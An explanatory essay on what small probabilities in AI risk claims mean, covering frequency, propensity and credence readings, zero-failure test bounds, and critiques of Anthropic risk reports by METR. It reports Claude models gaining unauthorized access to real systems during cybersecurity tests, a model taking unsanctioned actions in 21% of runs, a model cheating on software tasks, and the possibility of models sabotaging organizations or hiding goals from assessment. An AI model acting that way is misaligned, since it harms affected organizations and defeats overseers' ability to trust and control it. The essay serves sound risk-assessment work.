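# What a One-in-Ten-Thousand Chance of Catastrophic Misbehavior Means for a Deployed AI Model

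## Three readings of a small probability

People who build, test and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models often describe a model's danger as a small probability. A developer may write that the risk of catastrophic misbehavior is "very low", an outside evaluator may report a percentage, and a regulator may set a limit such as one in ten million per year. The arithmetic of such figures is mostly uncontroversial. Under the standard axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, a probability lies between 0 and 1, an event that is certain has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The axioms don't specify what the number measures. Philosophers have proposed several interpretations of probability to answer that question, and anyone judging a claim about an AI model needs at least three of them.

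Suppose that a company is about to release an AI assistant that talks with the public and can carry out tasks on its users' computers. The company's assessors worry about one defined misbehavior: the assistant switches off a security control without permission and hides the fact. Such an assistant writes by drawing each next piece of text at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The same prompt (the text that a user sends) can therefore lead to a harmless reply on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. Now consider three claims that share a figure:

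- (a) One conversation in 10,000 in ordinary use contains the misbehavior.
- (b) This prompt, sampled once, produces the misbehavior with chance 1 in 10,000.
- (c) The assessor's credence that the model has a hidden disposition leading to catastrophe during its deployment is 1 in 10,000.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden disposition is a lasting tendency to misbehave under some conditions that testing has not revealed. If users have a million conversations a day with the assistant, claim (a) implies about a hundred incidents a day, which someone with access to the logs could in principle count. Claim (b) implies no incidents unless a user sends that prompt. Claim (c) does not correspond to any count of incidents, because there is one model and one deployment, and the catastrophe either happens or does not.

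### Probability as frequency

Claim (a) gives a misbehavior rate and fits the frequency reading, in which a probability is the share of cases in a stated class where the event happens. John Venn developed the simplest version in 1876. He considered the proportions of male and female births and concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Philosophers now call this finite frequentism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), statisticians and scientists often assume it without saying so.

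The trouble starts with small numbers of cases. If the company has so far run the assistant in 5,000 conversations, the only possible frequencies are 0, 1 in 5,000, 2 in 5,000 and so on. On Venn's definition the probability then cannot be 1 in 10,000, whatever the model is like. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts down had, by the same reasoning, a probability of heads of exactly 0 or exactly 1. This is the problem of the single case, and it rules out any intermediate value for an event like the one in claim (c). There is an opposite problem too, since any odd collection of things yields a ratio. The encyclopedia's example is a class made up of its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, half of whose members are under seven feet tall. Nobody would call that half a probability, and a share of failures over an arbitrary heap of test prompts may be no better. (The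 share also changes with the reference class, the set of cases in which one places the case at hand.)

Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises tried to repair the view by defining probability as the value toward which the frequency would settle if the trials went on forever. Von Mises also required randomness, meaning that any subsequence chosen by a rule that looks only at earlier results, such as "take every conversation that directly follows an incident", must have the same limiting frequency as the whole sequence. He called sequences that meet these conditions collectives, and held that "probability" has no use outside them. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", and claim (c) would be meaningless for the same reason.

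Defining probability as a hypothetical limiting frequency has two problems. Any finite record is compatible with any limit, so ten million clean conversations would not, strictly speaking, constrain the hypothetical frequency. The limit also depends on the order of the trials. The frequency of even numbers among the positive integers tends to a half in the usual order, but it tends to a quarter if the integers are rearranged so that only every fourth one is even. The basic objection to the frequency reading is therefore that actual frequencies can mislead us about the probability, and infinite ones cannot be observed. Jer Steeger reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an analysis of what probabilities are.

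That verdict weakens claim (a) less than one might expect. An assessor can read claim (a) simply as a statement about a share of conversations, and use the counted share as evidence, though never conclusive, of how the model will behave in future conversations.

### Probability as propensity

Claim (b) gives a per-prompt chance, the probability that a model sampled once on a fixed prompt produces the behavior. The claim would make sense even if nobody had ever run the prompt. On the propensity reading, this probability is the strength of a physical setup's tendency to produce the event under stated conditions. Charles Sanders Peirce had the idea in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a certain "would-be", comparable to a person's habit. Karl Popper took it up in 1957 to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2".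 He attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, rather than to the die itself as Peirce had. For an AI model, the arrangement includes the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the prompt, any instructions the company adds, and the settings that govern the random draw. Changing any of these may change the probability.

Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), divides propensity theories into two kinds. In long-run theories, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce frequencies close to the probability over many repetitions. In single-case theories, it is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. In Popper's early long-run view, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land "3" about one-sixth of the time. In Ronald Giere's single-case view, it has a weak tendency to land "3" on the next throw, and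 one-sixth is the strength of that tendency. On the long-run reading, claim (b) means that the model has a strong tendency to misbehave about a hundred times in a million runs of the prompt. On the single-case reading, it means that the model has a very slight tendency to misbehave on the next run. Gillies prefers the long-run version because he thinks nobody can test a statement about a single-case propensity. Whether a computer that samples text has real propensities of either kind is also disputed.

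Critics complain that the word "propensity" names the thing without explaining it, much as Molière's doctor explains that opium brings sleep through its "dormitive virtue". Paul Humphreys raises a sharper objection in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. In the standard mathematics, if there is a probability of D given C, there is also a probability of C given D. A person who meets an acquaintance infected with influenza has some propensity to fall ill, but the illness has no propensity to have caused the meeting, which is already past. Since propensities run only forward in time, it seems that they cannot all be probabilities. Mauricio Suárez argues in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* that Gillies's version remains open to a variant of the same paradox. Some defenders have responded by writing new axioms for propensities.

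The paradox matters in practice because an investigator who finds a harmful reply in the logs may want to know how probable it is that a certain kind of prompt led to it. That is a sensible question about frequencies, or about what the investigator should believe, but not about any tendency of the reply. So a propensity can be the right thing to estimate for a fixed prompt, but a risk assessment will also contain conditional probabilities that are not propensities.

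### Probability as degree of belief

Claim (c) explicitly uses the subjective reading, in which the probability is a degree of belief that a person or group holds on stated evidence. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti used bets to make this idea precise. De Finetti defined your probability for an event as the rate at which you would exchange a sum paid only if the event happens for a guaranteed sum. If a ticket pays 10,000 units if the hidden disposition leads to catastrophe and nothing otherwise, the assessor in claim (c) considers 1 unit a fair price at which to buy or sell it.

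Credences of this sort must be consistent with one another. Suppose the assessor gives 1 in 10,000 to a catastrophe that begins with a cyberattack, 1 in 10,000 to one that begins with a biological weapon, and 1 in 10,000 to one that begins in either of these mutually exclusive ways. Using tickets that pay 10,000 units, a bettor can sell the assessor one on each separate route, for 2 units in all, and buy from the assessor one on "either" for 1 unit. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the assessor is certain to lose 1 unit. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Ramsey noted that credences that violate the probability axioms always expose their holder to a Dutch book, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that credences that obey the axioms never do. The usual subjective theory adds a rule for learning called conditionalization, which says that when you become certain of some evidence, your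 new credence in each proposition should equal your previous credence in it conditional on that evidence.

Betting is an awkward way to measure beliefs about catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but if he had won, he probably could not have spent it. People may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs, as a company with a product to sell does. Later writers therefore ask only what price a person considers fair for a bet, without requiring an actual bet, or infer credences from the person's preferences more generally.

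The more serious objection is that coherence is a weak requirement. Two assessors can read the same test reports and hold credences of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 without either being open to a Dutch book. Credences therefore need some further check against the world. Ramsey himself suggested that a habit of forming beliefs is good when the strength of the beliefs matches how often they turn out to be right, an idea behind later methods of scoring beliefs. Objective Bayesians go further and hold that the evidence largely determines what a reasonable person's credence should be. Until an assessor gives the evidence and the reasoning from it, readers learn little from claim (c) beyond how confident the assessor is.

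### From Salmon's criteria to practical questions

In 1966 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three criteria for judging an interpretation of probability. Admissibility requires that the numbers satisfy the axioms. Ascertainability requires some way, at least in principle, to find their values. Applicability requires that they be useful as what Bishop Butler called "the very guide of life". None of the three readings does well on all three criteria. Finite frequencies are easy to ascertain, but they depend too much on chance variation in the record. Limiting frequencies can't be observed, and they violate the Kolmogorov axiom that extends addition to infinitely many events. Humphreys' paradox casts doubt on whether propensities obey the axioms. Coherent credences obey the axioms and can be used directly in decisions, but connecting them to what happens in the world requires a separate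 argument.

Someone who has to act on the figure 1 in 10,000 can turn Salmon's criteria into three working questions.

The three claims differ in whether anyone can test them in practice, not only in principle. We can test claim (a) by counting how often the misbehavior occurs in conversations that resemble ordinary use, and claim (b) by sampling the prompt repeatedly. Claim (c) has no direct test, because nobody can rerun the deployment ten thousand times and see how often it ends badly, but evidence can still raise or lower the credence.

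Probabilities that meet the admissibility criterion can be added and multiplied, but only if they belong to the same system of probabilities, as do two credences of one coherent assessor or two shares of the same set of conversations. Adding the rate in claim (a) to the credence in claim (c) gives 2 in 10,000, but the sum is meaningless because the rate is a share of conversations and the credence is about a whole deployment.

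A probability used as a legal limit must also be enforceable. Applicability in Salmon's sense concerns guidance for the person who uses the probability, whereas a rule binds other people. A credence of 1 in 10,000 may be an excellent guide for the assessor who holds it and still be useless as a legal limit if a company can comply just by reporting a lower credence.

### Chance, ignorance and the Principal Principle

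Risk analysts distinguish two sorts of uncertainty, and the distinction applies to all three claims. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variability in the world, such as when different users ask for different things or the same prompt gets different replies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information would reduce it. If the per-prompt chance in claim (b) is known exactly, the remaining uncertainty about the next reply is aleatory. The uncertainty in claim (c) is largely epistemic. Training has fixed the weights by the day of release, so the model either has the disposition or does not, and the assessor does not know which. Claim (c) also involves some aleatory uncertainty, because the conditions that would trigger the disposition may or may not arise.

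The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, described in 1980 how a rational person's beliefs should respond to chances. Lewis was a subjectivist who thought that objective chances exist as well, and he called the link between the two the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, A is an outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time equals x, and E is any evidence that is admissible at that time, meaning that it bears on the outcome only by way of the chance. In plain words, if you are sure that the chance is x, believe in the outcome to degree x. Lewis illustrates it with a coin. If you are certain that the coming toss is fair, your credence in heads should be 50%, and it should stay there even if you learn that the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. You may be stubborn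 to remain certain, but given that certainty the record is beside the point. Evidence from after the toss is another matter. So is a reliable crystal ball, the example that Christopher Meacham uses in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* for inadmissible evidence. (Lewis later adopted a variant of the principle, as Meacham notes.)

Usually we are unsure what the chance is. Lewis reasons that we should then weight each possible chance by our credence in it and add up the results. Someone with credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80% should have credence 62% in heads.

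Under this rule, the same figure can represent two different states of knowledge. Suppose one assessor is certain that the chance in claim (b) is 1 in 10,000, while a colleague is 99% confident that it is 1 in a million and 1% confident that it is 1 in 100. The colleague's credence that the next sample goes wrong is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, which is also about 1 in 10,000. Now they run the prompt a thousand times and see no misbehavior. The first assessor has no reason to change their estimate. The colleague can almost rule out a chance of 1 in 100, because a thousand clean samples would then occur only about four times in 100,000, and by conditionalization the colleague's credence drops to roughly 1 in a million. Lewis calls uncertainty that rests on a known chance "resilient" because new admissible evidence does not remove it. The colleague's uncertainty came mostly from not knowing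 the chance, so the thousand samples removed most of it.

Chance also differs from frequency, even when the two have the same value. If every conversation independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehavior, a batch of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of no incidents, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The frequency in the batch can easily be zero or double the chance, even though the chance is the same in every conversation.

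An assessor can therefore use all three kinds of probability at once. They count incidents, use the count as evidence about the chances, and use the estimated chances to inform their credences about future conversations. They also keep a separate credence about a disposition that may never have shown up in any count. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, holds that no single interpretation captures every legitimate use of the word. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling*, likewise distinguishes propensities, probabilities and frequencies. This pluralism seems right for judging claims about AI models. If assessors state which reading each figure uses, the dispute over which reading gives the true nature of probability can stay open.

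### Safety cases

Figures of this kind increasingly appear in safety cases, documents that make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them.

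Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the name but omit much of the method. In their view, the AI versions argue mainly that a finished model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, and testing is one step among many. The criticism is especially strong for very small probabilities, because a model may pass every test when there are too few tests to tell a safe model from one that fails rarely.

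Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative objective under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody could observe such a frequency in the logs of a single system, so the number must be either a propensity that somebody infers from the design and the tests or somebody's credence. Buhl and colleagues don't specify which, and they also ask developers to explain how confident they are that each claim in the argument is true. A developer who follows their sketch will state both a probability of disaster and a degree of belief that this probability is right.

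## Finding out what a risk statement claims

A developer can publish both of those numbers and still leave readers unable to tell what would make either one true. Suppose that the company releasing the AI assistant writes: "The probability of serious misbehavior is 1 in 10,000." Before anyone can judge that sentence, the company has to supply six more items:

- the event and its severity, since an assistant that switches off a security control may or may not cause a catastrophe by doing so;
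- the unit of exposure, which is whatever follows the word "per" (a response, a conversation, a year, a whole deployment);
- the period, because users and their requests change;
- the conditions of use, including the safeguards that are running;
- the evidence;
- the person or group whose judgment it is.

A complete version might read: "In the six months after release, with our monitoring switched on, at most 1 in 10,000 conversations in the public product will involve the assistant switching off a security control without permission and hiding the fact. Our safety team estimates this from 400,000 pilot conversations."

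For a rate like this one, the first four items specify what would make the claim true, and the last two help readers decide whether to believe it. For a credence, which is someone's degree of belief, the last two are part of the claim. "There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a hidden disposition" is incomplete until the author adds who holds that belief and on what evidence.

### Per response, per conversation, per year, per deployment

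The unit of exposure affects the arithmetic most. Suppose again that the assistant has a million conversations a day, and also that each conversation contains ten responses and the company keeps the model in service for two years. The table applies the 1 in 10,000 figure to each of four units. The last column assumes that events are independent.

| 1 in 10,000 per... | Expected events in a year | Expected events in the deployment | Equivalent chance per conversation |
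|---|---|---|---|
| response | 365,000 | 730,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| conversation | 36,500 | 73,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| year | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | about 1 in 3.65 trillion |
| deployment | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 7.3 trillion |

The expected number of events in the first row is about seven billion times the number in the last. A company that promised "1 in 10,000" without stating the unit could mean either row.

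Converting expected numbers only requires multiplying the rate by the number of units. Calculating the chance of at least one event also requires an assumption about how the events are related. If they occur independently, with probability p in each of n units, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a conversation of ten responses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehavior, this gives just under 1 in 1,000, as in the first row. But if an assistant that misbehaves does so in all ten responses of a conversation, only 1 conversation in 10,000 contains any misbehavior. The rate per conversation differs by a factor of about ten between the two cases, even though the rate per response is the same.

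The third row shows why nobody can check a yearly limit for a rare catastrophe by counting conversations. At a million conversations a day, reaching 3.65 trillion would take 10,000 years. A figure per deployment has the further weakness that it changes when the company decides to keep the model in service longer.

### The reference class problem

Even a risk claim that states its unit and period depends on the class of cases it is based on. John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The probability assigned to it may differ from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Alan Hájek examined it in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007).

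The company could estimate the chance that the assistant causes a serious incident in its first year from how often similar models did so. Suppose none of the company's eight earlier models did, 3 of 60 leading models across the industry did, and 2 of the 10 models with control over users' computers did. The assistant belongs to all three classes, which give estimates of 0%, 5% and 20%. The company could also look only at this model on its own traffic, but that class contains a single deployment, and its first year isn't over.

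Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but this often doesn't single out one class. For example, an assessor may have decent statistics for the company's own models and for models that control computers, but almost none for the company's own models that control computers, which is the class the assessor most wants to use.

The measured rate of an incident can vary widely depending on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched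 about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of 1 in 120 million. A first automated pass had selected 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review, and counting only these gives a rate of 1 in 2.3 million.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a separate test of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Both the event counted and the test conditions differ slightly from those in the four earlier cases. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, whereas the earlier testers had told Claude that it had none. These rates are all correct counts, but none gives the rate in customers' conversations, because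 all the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests run without the safeguards Anthropic attaches to its released models.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem, usually treated as a difficulty for the frequency reading, affects the other readings too. A long-run propensity belongs to a set of repeatable conditions, and one deployment satisfies many such sets. Computers commonly make "random" choices with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Even for a single prompt, the chance of misbehavior may be 1 in 10,000 if the conditions are the weights, the prompt and the settings, but it is either 0 or 1 if they also include the seed and nothing else varies. Some single-case theorists avoid choosing a set of conditions by making a propensity depend on the complete state of the world at the time. But that state never recurs, so nobody can estimate such a propensity from repeated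 trials, and Hájek objects that these theories don't make clear why the number should guide anyone's decisions.

The reference class problem also arises for credences if assessors must match them to observed frequencies, because they then have to decide which frequencies to use. A subjectivist who requires only that credences be coherent doesn't need a reference class.

Hájek's proposal concerns the form of probability statements. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind by a ratio:

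P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Here P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Hájek instead takes conditional probability as basic. On this view, an incident has no single probability, only a probability given one condition or another. The 5% and the 20% in the example above then do not conflict, because one is the probability given that the assistant is a leading model and the other given that it controls computers.

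This removes what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem of how one event can have several probabilities. He concedes that an epistemological problem remains, because someone deciding whether to release the assistant still needs to know which conditional probability to act on. Conditioning on everything known about the model is a natural answer, but no other case matches all of that evidence, so the assessor can't take the number from observed frequencies and has to judge which similarities matter. A company that wants a low figure can also choose a condition that produces one. The best protection is probably to require the company to name its condition and publish the figures for the obvious alternatives.

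### Anthropic's "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic publishes judgments of this kind in periodic risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would, on their own, take misaligned actions (roughly, actions contrary to what their developer intends) that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic explained this phrase by writing that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which also leaves the risk unquantified.

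Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rates four threats in words. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI models and known types of chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel types of these weapons, and "very low" for automated research. The executive summary gives no probability for any of these phrases. It also calls all four risks "low", so "low" there includes "very low". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. A reader who applied that scale to Anthropic's "very low" would take it to mean any probability up to 1 in 10.

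Anthropic supplies some of the six items for sabotage. The event is that a model with powerful access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. Anthropic also gives a number for severity. It is most concerned with sabotage that would cause a relative increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The main model is Claude Opus 4.6, and the rating takes the company's monitoring and security into account. The rating table leaves out the unit of exposure and the period, so readers can't tell whether "very low" applies to a year, to the months until the next report or to the model's whole life.

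The sabotage only raises the likelihood of a later catastrophe, so the risk figure depends on which of the two events it refers to. Suppose the sabotage has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would raise the probability of the catastrophe from 2% to 3%. The probability of a catastrophe that would not have happened without the sabotage is then 1 in 10,000 multiplied by the one-percentage-point increase, or 1 in a million. Someone could reasonably call both figures "very low", although one is a hundred times the other.

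The argument behind the rating uses several kinds of probability. Anthropic writes that whistleblowing and morally motivated sabotage were "extremely rare in our testing", which is a frequency in a class of test scenarios. It also writes that the chance that Opus 4.6 has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that it pursues consistently across many situations, is very low. This chance can only be a credence, like claim (c). Anthropic also gives two conditional judgments of the kind Hájek recommends. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in checking their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

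Part of the argument also depends on the choice of reference class. Anthropic reasons that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was similar in training and capability and showed no warning signs in wide use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes the similarity. After seeing nonpublic information about the changes in scale and training, METR judged the changes too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted experiments showing that comparable changes had not altered models' behavior in the past. That request seems right, since whether two models belong in the same class is partly an empirical question.

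METR agreed with the overall rating of "very low but not negligible" but found significant problems in the reasoning for it. It was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, what absolute frequency of misaligned behavior would be compatible with dangerous goals. METR had data showing that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether that rate counts against Anthropic's claim or is the sort of failure the company already expected.

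METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR and Anthropic therefore used the same words for credences based on partly different evidence, and credences based on different evidence are different claims.

A staff survey shows how hard it can be to establish whose judgment a report contains. Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 could not soon do the work of an entry-level researcher relied mainly on 16 employees, none of whom said in their final answers that it could within three months. METR points out that five of them had first answered differently, with three saying this was likely and two saying it was already possible. All five changed their answers after follow-up questions, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. The survey's result therefore depends on which round of answers one counts.

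### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low". Readers can put these ratings in order, but they can't tell how far apart they are.

In a later system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The company had not concluded that its main argument was wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report's statement that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The change makes sense if the rating is a credence rather than a frequency, because a frequency does not rise when someone becomes less sure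 of it. Suppose an assessor thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall credence is about 1 in 9,000. If that confidence falls to 90%, the credence rises to about 1 in 1,000, although neither of the two chances has changed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also restructures the argument, which now mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long blog post by thezvi, gives the report's definitions with commentary. A particular computation that a model performs is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists. It is "pervasive" if it occurs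 over a broad enough range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the catastrophes in the threat model.

Anthropic then adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (fraction of the harm that remains unmitigated)

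| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's wording | Reading it mainly invites |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | Frequency, since assessors have instances to count |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Subjective, since the model either has it or does not |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | All three |

Known forms of misalignment are already likely to occur, and the dispute is about how much harm they cause. Assessors can count how often a model oversteps its instructions if they specify the class of tasks, but their estimate of the harm from a future case will still involve judgment.

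The claim about unknown pervasive misalignment resembles claim (c). Nobody can count cases of it, because any form of misalignment that somebody had observed would move to the "known" category. "Very unlikely" here expresses Anthropic's belief that it would have noticed such misalignment.

Context-dependent misalignment combines the readings. An assessor needs a credence that some triggering context exists, the share of conversations in which it comes up, and the chance that the model misbehaves when it does. Suppose these are 1 in 20, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2. Their product is 1 in 4 million per conversation, but no one should expect to see that rate in the logs, because the actual rate is zero if no trigger exists and 1 in 200,000 if one does. The 1 in 4 million average is a suitable probability for the next conversation, but it is misleading as a forecast of how many conversations will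 involve misbehavior.

The three factors also mean that "risk" in August was an expected harm rather than a probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of a million deaths both come to 100,000 expected deaths, so readers can't infer even a rough probability of catastrophe from a total described as "low". The headline claims use words instead of numbers throughout, with terms such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

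In the blog post, thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anybody can measure its terms. He also disagrees with Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it, and a company that has failed to detect a problem will probably not have mitigated it either. In Hájek's terms, the third factor has to be conditional on the failure of detection, so a record of safeguards catching ordinary misbehavior belongs to the wrong reference class. Anthropic concedes part of this by saying only "somewhat", and the low total for pervasive misalignment depends heavily on the first factor.

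### Reviewers, methods and risk tolerances

An outside review adds independent judgment only to the extent that the reviewers have their own evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review of the August misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

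METR had much more access when it examined the August section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15, the report's cutoff date, was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, and a reader who took "the risk is low" to mean "the model has not reached the warning level" would miss the disagreement about the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the section in the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", though the rating may still be correct.

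The name "risk report" suggests that Anthropic intends its risk statements as credences rather than measured frequencies. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the pilot as six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. He still prefers "risk report" to "safety case" because, to him, the older term implies rigorous methods grounded in frequency statistics. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case more loosely, and a well-argued credence could meet their definition. Still, Bowman's caution helps readers who might otherwise take "very low" for the kind of failure rate that an engineer calculates for a machine part.

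An estimate also needs to be compared with a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that a company is prepared to accept. A developer could state its tolerance in numbers even if its estimates remained rough, but few do. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and one of the most widespread gaps was the lack of quantitative risk tolerances.

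Buhl and colleagues sketched an example of such a tolerance, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. It specifies the event, the severity and the unit. If a developer adopted this limit and then estimated its risk at 1 in a million per year, outsiders could see that the estimate was ten times the limit. They could not show that a developer had exceeded its limit if it had only rated its risk "low" and promised to keep it "acceptable".

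## Testing the claim as a rate in expected use

Comparing an estimate with a limit is useful only if the estimate is roughly right. Claim (a) is the easiest of the three to check. The company will want to show that the assistant secretly disables a security control in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. Suppose its safety team runs conversations that resemble ordinary use, examines each one and finds nothing wrong. The team then has to work out how low a rate this result supports.

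### The zero-failure bound

If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The team can therefore look for the rate at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Setting p to 1 in 10,000 and solving for n gives 29,956, so about 30,000 clean conversations support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the 99% bound, which requires about 46,000 clean conversations.

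An upper confidence bound is a limit computed from test results by a method whose limits fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests. For a 95% bound, that share is 5%. If a model's true rate were slightly above 1 in 10,000 and many teams each tested it on 30,000 conversations, about 5% of them would see no misbehavior and wrongly report that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit. That probability would be a credence, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

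The zero-failure test is also hard on good models. A model that misbehaves in 1 conversation in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without an incident. Statisticians call the chance of passing a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. A team can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a few incidents and running a longer test:

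| Incidents allowed | Conversations needed for a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

The team must choose a row before the test starts. If it chooses the row for zero incidents, sees one, and then extends the test until the numbers look acceptable, a bad model gets several chances to pass and the consumer's risk rises above 5%. If engineers repair the model after an incident, the test must start over, because the earlier conversations were with a different model.

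With 400,000 pilot conversations, as in the complete risk statement earlier, the company could find up to 29 incidents and still report a 95% bound just under 1 in 10,000. After release, a product with a million conversations a day reaches 30,000 in about 43 minutes. For a claim of this size, collecting enough conversations is therefore easier than obtaining, before release, conversations like those the model will have afterward, and then judging correctly which of them contain the misbehavior.

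### OpenAI's deployment simulation

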